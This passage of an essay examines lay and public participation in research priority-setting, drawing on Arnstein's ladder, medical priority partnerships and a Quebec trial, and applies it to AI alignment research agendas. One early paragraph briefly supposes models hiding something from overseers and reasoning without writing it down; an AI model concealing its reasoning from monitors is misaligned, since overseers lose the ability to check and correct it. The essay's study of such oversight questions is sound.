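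These forecasts change quickly. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, still gave only even odds of a superhuman researcher before 2029. The forecasts changed mainly because METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario, and they later revised the figure to about 75%. The acceleration in late 2026 then surprised them, since even their most aggressive model had given it less than a 4% chance.

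Kapoor and colleagues also expect capabilities to improve quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. When they tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in safety-critical areas the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. If they are right, there is time for one partnership and probably several.

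If the short forecast is right, a careful expert survey and most three-year research grants would also come too late. Polanyi's method would be least affected, because a researcher can read a new result and change plans the same week. But there are faster ways to consult the public. The Collective Intelligence Project's wiki survey with OpenAI ran for two weeks, although its participants did not deliberate. And if AI systems take over the research, someone will still have to tell them what to study. Studies that now take a year might then take days, which would make a good list of problems more useful.

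At a slower pace, a list can go out of date while participants are still agreeing on it. Suppose a partnership had spent 2025 and 2026 agreeing that its first priority was better ways to check models' written reasoning. It would have finished just as the newest models were becoming able to solve harder problems without writing their reasoning down. If participants had instead asked for a reliable way to tell when a model is hiding something, researchers could have kept that priority and switched to a different method.

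## The view that participation usually becomes a formality

Some critics would like the public to have influence over research but doubt that institutions will give up that influence. They expect a company or funder to convene a panel and then carry on as planned, whereas advocates and opponents of lay participation both tend to assume that it would give lay people some influence.

### Arnstein's ladder

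The best-known version of this criticism is Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (1969). Arnstein had advised the American government on Model Cities, a programme for rebuilding poor neighbourhoods, and complained that officials measured participation by how many people came to meetings or answered questionnaires. For Arnstein, participation means power over the result. Arnstein's ladder has eight rungs, grouped into three broad levels, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top.

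The lowest level is nonparticipation, where organisers use people to make a project look good, or try to change the people instead of the project. *Why Should People with Lived Experience Be Included in the DSM Revision*, a paper on psychiatry's diagnostic manual, quotes a trans researcher with experience of mental illness whose boss wanted to present them as leading a project they "had nothing to do with". The researcher attributed this to "optics".

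At the middle level, called tokenism, people receive information, give opinions or sit on a committee, but others still make the decisions. *A framework for public involvement at the design stage* quotes a researcher who left a patient group's suggestions out of a funding bid because the group "didn't really get what we are doing".

The top level is citizen power, where people share decisions or make them alone. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes one example, Masakhane, a grassroots community working on machine translation for African languages. More than 400 people from over 20 countries took part. Anyone could join, and members worked out the research process together and voted on meeting agendas. They produced 46 machine translation benchmarks, including ones for translating English into 39 African languages.

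Arnstein admits that the ladder is a simplification and that real life might need 150 rungs. It also ranks exercises by how much power they give participants rather than by their results. In Denver, planners assumed that residents whose local shops overcharged them needed consumer education. Residents explained that the shops also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, so the programme set up credit institutions instead. This was consultation, which Arnstein says is a sham if nothing else accompanies it, yet it greatly improved the plan. Denver should satisfy someone who wants participation for its results, but not someone who thinks residents had a right to decide, because the planners were free to ignore them.

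Arnstein's evidence on how people get power is more discouraging. Residents gained a significant share of power in only about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities, and in all but one of those they got it by making angry demands. Like the AIDS activists, they had some leverage, because they could threaten to oppose a city's application for federal money.

### Tokenism in medical research

Definitions of tokenism in medicine differ in how easily outsiders can apply them. *Reflections on patient engagement by patient partners* (Richards, Poirier and colleagues, 2023), written by six Canadians who have joined research teams as patients or carers, defines tokenism as inviting people without wanting them there or listening to them. *Understanding meaningful public involvement in health and social care research*, a summary from the publicly funded British research group NIHR ARC NENC, defines it as inviting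 people to collaborate but giving them no real opportunity to change the research. Outsiders can't see whether a researcher wanted someone there, but they have a better chance of finding out whether that person could change anything.

Richards and colleagues have 78 years of experience between them, and their examples are mostly mundane. Teams invited them to join grant applications too close to the deadline to influence the content, and sometimes never told them whether the application had succeeded. They were often the only patient on a team. Some teams made decisions without them or never asked them how the work had gone. Others took so long to repay expenses that it affected patients' finances. *The Importance of Lived Experience*, a review of 107 articles by Mah, Dobson and Thomson, also found delayed payments, particularly to people without a bank account or on state benefits. Late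 payment probably changes who takes part, because only some people can afford to wait.

Such complaints are common. *Facilitators of and barriers to patient and public involvement* (Evans, Da Cunha Lewin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 51 studies of involvement in mental health research at universities. More than half reported limited or late involvement, and some described researchers recruiting people who would not challenge the status quo. *A Systematic Review on Patient and Public Involvement in Research*, which covers childhood communication difficulties, found that two-thirds of studies confined involvement to consultation or to early phases such as choosing priorities, and it treats this as a sign of tokenism. But someone who wants to change a research agenda should want people involved early, even if they are not involved later.

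None of this shows what share of projects are tokenistic. Evans and colleagues included only studies that discussed what helps or hinders involvement, so problems may well be more common in their sample than in projects generally. Richards and colleagues combined their experiences into anonymous examples and did not count them. The wider literature is weak too. The National Elf Service, a website that summarises health research, reports that 29 of the 42 reviews covered by one overview were of low or critically low quality. *Patient engagement in research*, another systematic review, found no comparative studies of the harms of involvement or the barriers to it. NIHR ARC NENC adds that research teams often don't say who judged what difference the public had made.

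Questionnaires like the one described in *Development and pre-testing of the Patient Engagement In Research Scale (PEIRS)* at least collect patients' own views, but patients can enjoy meetings that change nothing. The evidence supports the claim that tokenism is widespread, but not that most involvement is tokenistic.

Funders cause some of the problem. A panellist in *Exploring perceived barriers, drivers, impacts and the need for evaluation* thought researchers involved the public because "it ticks the boxes for funding". In *Early-career researchers’ views on ethical dimensions of patient engagement in research*, the issue that panellists ranked second out of ten was promising involvement to win a grant and then not really doing it. They also acknowledged that they might alter a study's protocol to qualify for such grants. *The ultimate power play in research* points out that few funders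 pay for researchers and patients to get to know each other before they apply. If an alignment funder simply required applicants to consult the public, many would probably invite people only in the last week before the deadline.

Token involvement can also make real involvement look useless. *Measuring the impact of participatory research in psychiatry* describes a vicious circle in which researchers who doubt the value of involvement do it half-heartedly, see no benefit and conclude that they were right. If so, a disappointing result from token involvement is weak evidence of what real involvement could achieve. But advocates could use this argument to explain away any failure, so they need to say whether an exercise was tokenistic before they see its results.

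### The trained lay member

Even an institution that wants to share power has to decide how much to teach its lay members. People who know little about a subject are easy to overrule. Arnstein describes a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, about where to put six playgrounds in a neighbourhood that was half Black and half white. Several Black representatives objected that four would go to the white district. An official replied with a long technical explanation of land costs. Most residents did not understand it, and they approved the plan.

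Residents who had studied land costs would have been harder to put off. But lay members who learn to think like planners or researchers may stop noticing what outsiders notice. Some AIDS activists made this criticism of their most expert colleagues. Recruitment makes the problem worse. Mah and colleagues found that advisers were often older, white and highly educated, with professional backgrounds, and that many had done similar work before. *Comment on “Reflections on patient engagement by patient partners”* (Zaratin, Khan and Graffigna, 2023) calls for rethinking how research uses the "expert patient".

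The reply is that skilled patient partners are effective because of their training. Researchers can listen politely to a patient's story and then run the study they had planned, but it is harder to ignore a patient who can explain why the chosen outcome measure will miss the symptom that troubles people most. Richards and colleagues object both to researchers who underestimate patients' skills and education and to those who tell patients they need a particular graduate degree. Researchers can therefore dismiss patients as ignorant if they lack training or as unrepresentative if they have it.

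How much harm training does depends on why someone is participating. A patient who learns statistics still has the disease, so training does little harm if the organiser wants to know what living with it is like. The harm is greater if members are supposed to represent the general public, because each month of training makes them less typical.

Arnstein suggests avoiding the dilemma by giving lay groups money to hire and fire their own experts. New Haven gave $110,000 of its $117,000 planning grant to a residents' corporation, which used it to hire its own planners and consultants. A panel advising a company on alignment could similarly employ a researcher with no ties to that company. Its members could then challenge technical claims without becoming specialists, though they would still have to trust the researcher, and suitable advisers might be hard to find.

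### The same criticism in AI

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn AI researchers against "participation-washing". They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label images, or solve the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, do work that improves AI systems, often without being paid or even knowing it. Consultation is short-term and can become a performance in which experts hold workshops and ignore what they hear. Participation as justice requires long partnerships that benefit both sides, and Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies can manage it. AI companies make money by selling one system in many places, while good participation has to suit the people and the place, so it gets more expensive as the product spreads. This is a serious objection to consulting the public about a chatbot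 with a billion users, but a weaker one to consulting them about a research agenda, because a funder has only one agenda and could start with one panel.

Birhane and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, favour participation but worry about who profits from it. A company could use the data that Masakhane's volunteers collected to build products that do little for African communities. They also argue that exercises run by private companies cannot replace democratic politics. They add that benefits such as a sense of empowerment are gradual and hard to measure, so cost-benefit analysis may miss them. That may be true, but anyone who claims that participation improves research still needs to give examples of research that it improved.

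Studies of actual practice mostly support the critics. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) examined 80 papers on AI systems designed with participatory methods. All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface, but only eight involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose, and none let them rule out AI as a solution. Project leads chose most of the participants, and fewer than a quarter of the papers described meeting the same people more than once. One practitioner told the researchers, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was better than nothing.

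In *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine practitioners at AI companies and three outside experts. They concluded that companies' piecemeal approach gave participants no decision-making power. An employee of a large company recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Another interviewee wanted to do more participatory work but thought making language models truthful would take priority. One company had asked members of the public to discuss AI models in general terms, but the discussion was too unfocused to be useful. A panel on a subject as abstract as alignment could have the same problem. Most interviewees were already interested in participation, so ordinary practice was probably worse. But the interviews ended in January 2023, before OpenAI and Anthropic ran their best-known public exercises.

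More recent evidence is similar. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed 130 AI practitioners. 28% said their system affected the general public, and 4% said they had involved the public. None of the ten practitioners they interviewed had worked out a system's objectives with its users or other affected people. Nearly all said their own management or the customer's had imposed the objective. Most survey respondents came from an online pool, so the results describe commercial AI in general better than they describe the leading companies.

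Mushkani (2026) reports more hopeful findings in *Voices in the Loop*. Across 131 mostly public, civic and humanitarian projects, people took part more often in problem formulation, evaluation and governance than in model development or training. However, Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, so the collection shows that early participation is possible but not that it is common.

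None of these studies looked at who chooses the questions in alignment research. They are mainly about products, where companies have strong commercial reasons to consult customers but weak ones to consult anyone else. Research teams may have more freedom, and some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed said so.

### How to recognise a formality

The failures in medicine, city planning and AI suggest four tests that an outsider can apply to any participation exercise without guessing the organisers' motives.

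| Test | What to check | Sign of tokenism |
|---|---|---|
| Who framed the question? | Whether participants could add or reword options | Staff wrote the whole list |
| What could not be said? | Which answers the organisers ruled out, and whether participants could refuse to go on | Participants could discuss how to do something but not whether to do it |
| Who had to respond? | Whether a named decision-maker promised in advance to answer, and by when | The results went to nobody in particular |
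| What changed? | Plans and budgets before and after | The organisers list meetings held and people reached |

Framing can distort even an honest survey. Arnstein reports that poor mothers repeatedly told surveyors they most wanted playgrounds. Most did not know what else they could ask for, and Arnstein suspects they would have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known free health insurance was possible. A panel that ranks five research topics picked by a company is in much the same position.

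Limits on what people can say are harder to spot, because organisers rarely announce them. One check is whether participants have ever refused something and had their refusal upheld. Birhane and colleagues describe how Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, then kept companies from obtaining the recordings. In alignment, a panel might want to recommend that a company delay a model until researchers can test it properly. If the company won't discuss release dates, it should say so at the start.

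An exercise can let participants help frame the questions and still lack a committed audience, meaning a funder or company that has promised to respond to the results. In a James Lind Alliance partnership, for instance, patients and carers supply many of the questions, but funders are generally free to ignore the Top 10 priorities.

The question of what changed is the most important and the easiest to get wrong. If nothing changed, the organisers may have ignored the panel, or the panel may have agreed with the experts. If something did change, the organisers may have already planned it. A company could remove much of this doubt by publishing its research plan before the panel meets.

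## Does lay involvement change which questions rank highest?

Organisers of medical priority-setting exercises seldom record what experts would have ranked highest without lay people. Most bring patients and clinicians together from the start and publish only the list they agree on, so the best-known evidence compares these joint lists with the research already under way. One randomised trial did compare professionals working alone with professionals working alongside patients, but they set priorities for improving care, not for research.

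### How a partnership reaches its Top 10

Many of the joint lists come from priority setting partnerships that follow the method of the James Lind Alliance. A partnership starts with a steering group, often about 12 people, who represent patients, carers and clinicians. A neutral adviser from the Alliance chairs the group. The group usually meets every month and decides the partnership's scope early on. For example, it might include only adults or leave out questions about what causes the condition.

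The group then runs an open survey in which patients, carers and clinicians write down, in their own words, the questions they want research to answer. More than 2,500 people responded to the type 2 diabetes partnership's survey. The partnership's information specialist drops questions that are out of scope or already answered. A question counts as unanswered if no up-to-date, reliable systematic review (a summary of all comparable studies) addresses it, or if such a review shows that the answer is still uncertain.

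The remaining questions, ideally no more than 60 or 70, go into a second survey. Respondents choose the ten they consider most important and sometimes rank them. The Alliance advises against asking people to rate every question on a scale, because the scores come out too close together to be useful.

Organisers count the votes of patients and carers separately from those of clinicians, so that the larger group can't outvote the smaller. Suppose that 200 clinicians and 50 patients each choose ten questions from a list of 40. Question X gets 150 votes from clinicians and 5 from patients, while question Y gets 60 from clinicians and 40 from patients. X would win on total votes, 155 to 100. But the organisers rank the questions within each group, give 40 points for first place, 39 for second and so on, and add the two groups' points. If X is 1st among clinicians and 30th among patients, it scores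 40 + 11 = 51. If Y is 5th among clinicians and 1st among patients, it scores 36 + 40 = 76 and ranks above X.

About 25 questions go on to a one-day workshop of 12 to 30 patients, carers and clinicians, who rank them all at home beforehand. In the morning they split into three mixed groups. Each group discusses the questions and puts them in order, using cards that may show on the back how patients and clinicians voted in the survey. The organisers then add up each question's positions, and the lowest total comes first. Here is a small example with five questions instead of 25:

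| Question | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Total | Combined position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 | 5 |

C wins although no group put it first, and B would miss a Top 3 despite being one group's favourite. Adding up positions favours questions that everyone finds fairly important over questions that a few people find extremely important. Those people get another chance in the afternoon, when participants form new mixed groups and rank the questions again, starting from the combined order. The organisers add up the new positions, and then all the participants discuss the result and agree on the Top 10, voting if necessary. The University of York describes a workshop on medically unexplained symptoms that worked this way, with four groups and 17 questions.

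The Alliance accepts that different people on a different day could produce a different list. Small differences in rank therefore mean little, and it makes more sense to ask what kinds of question reach the Top 10.

Patients' questions can also be discarded before anyone votes. In *Missed opportunities for impact in patient and carer involvement*, Snow, Crocker and Crowe (2015) studied the partnership on type 1 diabetes, which accepted only questions about treatment and discarded 249 of the 1,143 suggestions it received. Among patients and carers, 36% had at least one suggestion discarded, compared with 17% of other respondents. Many of the discarded questions were about curing or preventing the disease or understanding its causes. The steering group had no patient representatives at that stage.

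At the final workshop, patients and carers noticed that questions about a cure were missing and asked to restore them. The partnership agreed, but narrowed them to whether stem cell therapy is an effective treatment or cure. The Alliance has since let partnerships consider questions beyond treatment. Snow and colleagues warn that a study of patients' influence may measure only how much influence the organisers allowed.

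### Joint priorities and existing research

The Alliance exists partly because of a study of arthritis research. Tallon, Chard and Dieppe (2000), in *Relation between agendas of the research community and the research consumer*, collected published and unpublished studies of treatments for osteoarthritis of the knee. Of these, 550 (59%) were about drugs and 238 (26%) about surgery. The researchers then held focus groups and surveyed people who use such research, including patients, doctors and physiotherapists. Of 67 survey respondents, 24 gave knee replacement the highest priority for research and 14 chose education and advice. In a letter published the same year, *Consumer involvement in research is essential*, they reported that 112 people with the condition used a wider range of treatments than the research literature suggested.

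The survey was small, and its most popular answer was an operation, so it doesn't show that respondents had turned against conventional medicine. It also compared past studies with the studies respondents wanted next. Someone who relies on drugs could reasonably want the next study to be about something else, because hundreds of drug studies already exist.

*Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* looked for the same pattern across many conditions. Crowe and colleagues classified the 126 treatments mentioned in the priorities of the first 14 partnerships, which covered subjects from asthma to pressure ulcers. They compared these with the treatments in random samples of clinical trials that recruited patients in Britain and were registered between 2003 and 2012.

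| Source | Treatments mentioned | Drugs, vaccines and biological treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities of 14 partnerships | 126 | 23 (18%) |
| Non-commercial trials | 1,069 | 397 (37%) |
| Commercial trials | 798 | 689 (86%) |

The figure for commercial trials is unsurprising because drug companies have products to sell. Charities and public funders usually don't, so the figure for non-commercial trials is more informative. Drugs made up twice as large a share of those trials as of the partnerships' priorities. Well over half of the treatments in the priorities were neither drugs nor procedures such as surgery. They included exercise, psychological therapy, education and changes to services.

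The gap may be smaller than Crowe and colleagues found. The trial registry they used mostly lists clinical trials, and researchers may study services or therapies in other ways. The National Elf Service suggests that other databases might have contained more studies of non-drug treatments. Drug trials are also usually easier to design and interpret than trials of a new way of organising care, so researchers may study drugs even if they agree that how care is organised matters. Sally Crowe and Katherine Cowan, who co-wrote the study, had also worked with the Alliance, whose purpose is to correct this kind of mismatch.

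Even if the gap is as large as it looks, lay people may not be the cause. Clinicians helped to write and rank the priorities, and researchers who did not treat patients could not vote, so the difference could come from patients, from clinicians, or from excluding those researchers. A panel of nurses and physiotherapists might have asked for fewer drug trials even without patients. The same uncertainty applies to the best-known success, the asthma partnership, whose list led to a trial. The chair of a British respiratory research group said that nobody would have identified breathing exercises as a popular subject without the partnership, but it included clinicians too.

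Funders might also reduce the mismatch on their own. Crowe and colleagues note that the British trials from 1980 to 2002 that researchers proposed were mainly about drugs, cancer and heart disease. The range of treatments and conditions was much wider in trials funded by government health bodies that set their own priorities and then asked for proposals. So part of the mismatch may come from letting researchers propose the topics, and a funder could reduce that part by writing its own list of priorities.

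Some partnerships show patients' and clinicians' preferences separately. In the one on type 2 diabetes, these differed so much in the second survey that the steering group refused to combine them. It sent each group's top choices to the workshop, 23 questions in all, and added one that Black, Asian and minority ethnic respondents had ranked highly. In a partnership on adult social work, three groups' Top 10 lists contained 21 different questions, where complete agreement would have produced 10 and no overlap 30. With differences this large, lay people could change a list considerably, but it is not known how the professionals would have ranked the questions after two days of discussion among themselves.

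The difference between patients' and researchers' priorities looks smaller when clinicians are left out of the comparison. *Does funded research reflect the priorities of people living with type 1 diabetes?* (Boddy, Cowan and colleagues, 2017) compared 859 questions from patients and carers with 172 British research projects. It used the original questions, including those that the type 1 diabetes partnership had discarded, and found substantial overlap. Patients and researchers both wanted better ways to monitor blood sugar, prevent complications and find the causes of the disease.

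The two sides differed more over particular questions within those broad areas. Patients wanted alternatives to painful injections, which none of the funded projects addressed. On the delivery of care, Boddy and colleagues point out that patients worried about services they couldn't get, while researchers worried about services that patients didn't use. Patients asked why they could not get enough test strips and why services were better in some places than others. Researchers were more interested in why patients skipped their medication or missed eye screening.

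How much the two agendas overlap depends partly on how broadly topics are defined. Boddy and colleagues counted a project on a laboratory test for immune cells as a match for patients' questions about causes and cures. That seems fair, but narrower categories would have shown less agreement. Similarly, a lay panel on alignment might endorse the experts' headings, such as monitoring or evaluation, and still want quite different studies under them.

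### A randomised trial in Quebec

Boivin, Lehoux and colleagues (2014), in *Involving patients in setting priorities for healthcare improvement*, provide the comparison that the partnerships lack. To their knowledge, theirs was the first trial of involving patients in healthcare decisions that affect a whole population. It took place in Abitibi-Témiscamingue, a region of Quebec with about 145,000 people and six local health centres. In 2010 and 2011 the regional health authority required each centre to choose priorities for improving the care of chronic diseases such as diabetes. It wrote those priorities into the centre's financial contract, so the participants were making a real decision.

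All six communities chose from the same menu of 37 indicators of healthcare quality. To prepare it, Boivin, Lehoux and colleagues (*Target for improvement*, 2011) found 1,489 indicators in existing sources, kept the 801 that met their criteria, removed duplicates and asked five experts to cut the list further. The final indicators covered topics as varied as whether family doctors accept new patients, the treatment of heart failure and the local smoking rate.

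The trial's 172 participants were 83 patients and 89 professionals, including doctors, nurses and managers. A researcher selected the patients at random from a pool of candidates, balancing age, gender, income and health, and excluded anyone who had trained or worked as a health professional. Every patient then attended a one-day meeting to describe their own care, learn about local services and vote for five of the 37 indicators.

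Boivin and colleagues then randomly assigned three communities to involve patients and three to act as controls. In the communities that involved patients, professionals saw how all the patients had voted and then spent two days choosing priorities with five or six of them. In the control communities, professionals spent two days choosing priorities among themselves, without seeing the patients' votes. The moderators and discussion method were similar in both groups. The communities were more than 100 kilometres apart, and the researchers found no sign that information had passed between them.

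The main outcome was how far patients and professionals agreed. The researchers ranked the 37 indicators by the proportion of patients who chose each one, did the same for professionals, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Communities | Agreement before | Agreement after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With patients | 0.27 | 0.69 | +0.42 |
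| Professionals only | 0.18 | 0.19 | +0.01 |

The two changes differ by 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.58). Boivin and colleagues call this a 41% increase in agreement, but it is a difference between correlations and doesn't mean that 41% more people agreed.

Both patients and professionals changed their priorities, so the rise in agreement did not come only from patients giving in. Professionals moved towards timely appointments, which patients had favoured, and away from collaboration among healthcare organisations, which few patients had supported. Patients moved towards support for self-care, which professionals favoured, and away from respect and empathy, which had little support from professionals. In the control communities, no professional chose timely appointments as a priority, although they were the patients' second choice.

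In their final priorities, communities that involved patients put more weight on self-care, access to primary care, patients' involvement in treatment decisions, and partnerships with community organisations. Professionals who set priorities on their own put more weight on collaboration among healthcare organisations, the technical quality of care for single diseases, and reducing emergency visits.

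It is unclear why patients stopped prioritising respect and empathy. They may have concluded that a health centre can't do much about them, or they may have deferred to professionals who knew more. The patients who took part in the deliberation were also more likely to have been to college or university (10 of the 17, compared with 42% of all the patients), though with so few people this difference could be due to chance.

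Involving patients added 17% to the cost of setting priorities, an average of $9,427 per community, and groups took 10% longer to agree. About a third of the extra money went on participants' pay, meals and travel. Setting priorities normally costs much less than acting on them, so a panel like this would add little to the expenses of a funder that gives $1 million grants.

The trial had only three communities on each side, so the confidence interval is wide and the size of the effect is uncertain. It combined patients' votes with face-to-face deliberation, so it can't show whether the votes alone would have been enough. It also took place in small communities with strong official support.

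More importantly for alignment, the participants were choosing how to improve healthcare, not what to research. Patients know from experience whether they can get an appointment, but they know much less about which research project is likely to succeed. They might have had less influence if the professionals could have objected that a problem was scientifically hopeless. Experts had also prepared the list of options, and two items were added after patients and professionals commented on a draft. The trial therefore shows that patients can change the order of a list, but not that they can come up with questions experts have missed.

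Professionals' willingness to use the results was high, and about the same whether or not patients had helped to choose them. The trial may have been too small to detect a difference, and Boivin and colleagues did not test whether the new priorities changed anyone's care.

Still, this is the best evidence that lay people can change a group of professionals' top priorities. The patients were paid, had a day's preparation and a skilled moderator, and took part alongside several other patients. Boivin and colleagues contrast this with the common practice of putting one or two unprepared patients on a committee chaired by a professional, and their result provides little evidence about whether that would work.

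### Themes across many lists

If patients tend to shift priorities in the same direction, the same themes should appear in lists for different diseases. *Priorities of patients, caregivers and health‐care professionals for health research* (Levelink, Voigt‐Barbarowicz and Brütt, 2020) reviewed 34 lists in which patients or carers made up at least a third of the people ranking the questions. Of the 331 highest-ranked priorities, 148 were about treatment but only 25 (just under 8%) were about medication. Another 62 were about patients themselves, including how they cope with disease and what information they need.

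Crocker, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom*, analysed 515 priorities from 51 British partnerships that reported between 2016 and 2020. They looked for themes that appeared in at least three partnerships and spanned more than one area of health. A priority could belong to more than one theme.

| Theme | Share of the 515 priorities | Partnerships that included it (of 51) |
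|---|---|---|
| Treatment and management | 63% | 51 |
| Services and systems | 16% | 31 |
| Causes and prevention | 15% | 30 |
| Quality of life | 14% | 38 |
| Screening and diagnosis | 10% | 26 |
| Social influences and impacts | 8% | 25 |
| Caregivers and families | 6% | 22 |

Quality of life accounts for only one priority in seven but appears in three-quarters of the partnerships. Managing one's own condition appears in 29 partnerships, and the benefits and risks of drugs in 18. These lists lean towards the practical problems of living with an illness, which fits what patients asked for in Quebec. However, clinicians helped to make the lists, as they did in the earlier comparison.

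The lists also reflect what organisers asked for. Levelink and colleagues found priorities about the healthcare system in 24% of the lists from James Lind Alliance partnerships but in 82% of those made with unrelated methods, probably because the Alliance used to ask specifically about treatments. Similarly, only four of the 515 priorities in the British analysis were about finding a cure, but that doesn't show that patients care little about cures, given how the type 1 diabetes partnership treated such questions.

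Patients don't always want the same things, either. In Quebec, their involvement led professionals to give less priority to collaboration among healthcare organisations. But *Identifying research priorities for chronic disease management in primary care* reports that an Irish partnership ranked better exchange of information between hospitals and primary care first, and non-drug treatments second. Patients' priorities probably depend on what is going wrong where they live, so an alignment funder can't replace a panel with a general list of what the public wants.

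Lay involvement also changed how Crocker and colleagues sorted the priorities. They began with the classification British health funders use to describe their grants, then asked 11 people with lived experience, most of whom had already taken part in partnerships, to group a sample of priorities in ways that made sense to them. Three of the seven main themes came from involving people outside academic research: quality of life, caregivers and families, and social influences and impacts. The funders' classification had no separate category for quality of life, so a funder relying on it would struggle to tell how much it was spending on a subject that most partnerships had put in their Top 10.

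## Do lay priorities change what gets funded?

After a Top 10 is published, a funder still has to decide to pay for each priority, and researchers have to want to do the work. Studies that followed medical priorities through these stages suggest that a list has a modest effect by itself and a larger one when an organisation with a research budget adopts it.

### How often a priority leads to a study

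The largest count is Tatum's analysis of 525 Top 10 priorities from James Lind Alliance partnerships. It found that 17% led to funded research, which is about 90 questions, or fewer than two per list. A broader measure also counted other follow-on work, such as a commissioning brief, in which a funder describes a study it wants researchers to propose. By that measure, 45% of priorities led to funded research or other follow-on work, just over four per list.

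Priorities were more likely to lead to funded research if they were near the top of a list, or if they specified a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome, which medical researchers call the PICO format. "In adults with asthma, do breathing exercises reduce attacks more than medication alone?" has all four elements, and a researcher could design a trial from it. "How can people with asthma live better?" would need a lot more work first. Of the types of research that Tatum compared, only the evaluation of treatments had a significant positive association with funding. Priorities that contained a single question were also more likely to lead to follow-on work of some kind, but only about 40 of the 525 priorities contained more than one.

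The link between rank and funding could mean that funders pay attention to the lists, or that patients, clinicians and funders recognise the same important problems. In the second case, funders might have paid for the research anyway. A fairer test would compare questions that barely made a Top 10 with those that barely missed it. Small differences in rank are partly luck, so the two groups should be about equally important. If funders supported the first group much more often, the list would be the likely reason.

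The finding about format is a problem for anyone who wants lay people to broaden the agenda. Many of the subjects that stand out in joint lists, such as quality of life and the organisation of services, are hard to put in the form of a treatment trial. Early partnerships, which were limited to treatments, tried to write their questions in the PICO format. The leader of one told interviewers for Staley and Crowe's *More Than a Top 10* (2019) that its priorities were "instantly fundable" by the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), a large British public funder. When the Alliance widened its scope, it accepted more of the questions patients wanted to ask, but it probably also made the lists harder to fund.

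### What researchers and funders do with a list

*What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?* (Staley, Crowe and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with 20 people who between them knew 25 partnerships, including 13 people who had led one. None described a researcher who had changed plans to take up a priority, or who had dropped a subject because it was missing from a list. Researchers mostly cited a Top 10 to support studies they already planned to do.

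Only three of the interviewees were researchers who had used a list without taking part in the partnership, so the interviews can't show that researchers never change their plans. But the interviewers had advertised for researchers who had worked with the priorities, and these researchers should be among the most likely to change their plans because of them.

A list could still change the agenda without changing any researcher's plans. Suppose two researchers apply for one grant, each with a long-standing favourite topic, and the funder chooses the one whose topic is in the Top 10. The money then goes to a different question than it would have without the list. A list can also encourage a willing researcher to continue. One interviewee had the Top 10 printed out beside her as she wrote an application, and seeing it convinced her that the work was worth the effort.

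The first of these effects depends on the funder, and funders varied widely. One partnership's leader recalled a senior manager at a funding body saying, "We don't have to take any notice of these PSPs." Another leader had twice sent a Top 10 to a senior member of staff at a funder, who later said they had never seen it. A manager at a funding organisation said the lists were one source of ideas among several, and the organisation had to answer to many groups besides patients. None of this is unreasonable, but a partnership that has spent 18 months agreeing on its priorities may then find that the funder has no procedure for considering them.

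Some funders responded but got the question wrong. A partnership on young people's mental health asked how parenting styles affect the results of treatment. Funders thought this meant how parents' own mental illness affects their children, which had already been researched a lot. Staley and colleagues also heard about a funder that wrote a call for proposals without consulting anyone from the partnership. The call was so poorly worded that nobody could write a proposal to answer it, and the money went unspent.

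Patients and carers can prevent such mistakes if they stay involved. After a partnership on childhood disability asked about managing continence problems, NIHR invited proposals for a survey of current practice in the health service. Parents who were helping researchers apply pointed out that the survey would miss everything families did for themselves. The researchers added this care to their application and won the grant, and two of the parents became co-investigators.

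Doctors and patients disagree strongly about whether Lyme disease can become chronic and how to treat it. The patient organisation that led the 2012 Lyme disease partnership could not recruit any clinical researchers to the steering group, and its leader felt that some clinical researchers thought the exercise "shouldn't even be happening". Seven years later, no research in Britain had addressed any of the partnership's priorities, though researchers in Norway and the Netherlands had shown some interest. A lay panel on alignment could meet the same reaction if its top priority were a subject that most researchers considered confused or unscientific.

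Partnerships also run out of people to promote their lists. One leader thought a Top 10 needs at least two years of work by someone who feels it is "their baby". Kim Thomas, who worked on partnerships for both eczema and cellulitis, a skin infection, found that the eczema list did better because a patient charity supported it. Cellulitis had no charity, so its list lacked what Thomas called "a critical mass of people willing to keep it up in the air".

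### Charities that moved their own money

The clearest cases of influence come from charities that led a partnership and also fund research. The MS Society, a British multiple sclerosis charity, built its research strategy around the top few priorities from its 2013 partnership. It contributed just over £1 million to a trial of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, in people with progressive MS. NIHR and an American charity paid most of the remaining cost, about £4 million. The Society's research director said the investment would have been "really difficult" to justify if the subject had not been a top priority.

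The same list included the question of which early treatment works best, but at first only one researcher was interested. The Society formed a working group with a wider range of expertise and paid for a literature review. The group then designed a trial, but British funders turned it down. The researchers adapted the proposal with American colleagues, and the American Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI) agreed to pay about $10 million. The charity created the research capacity that the priority needed, which publishing a list alone could not have done.

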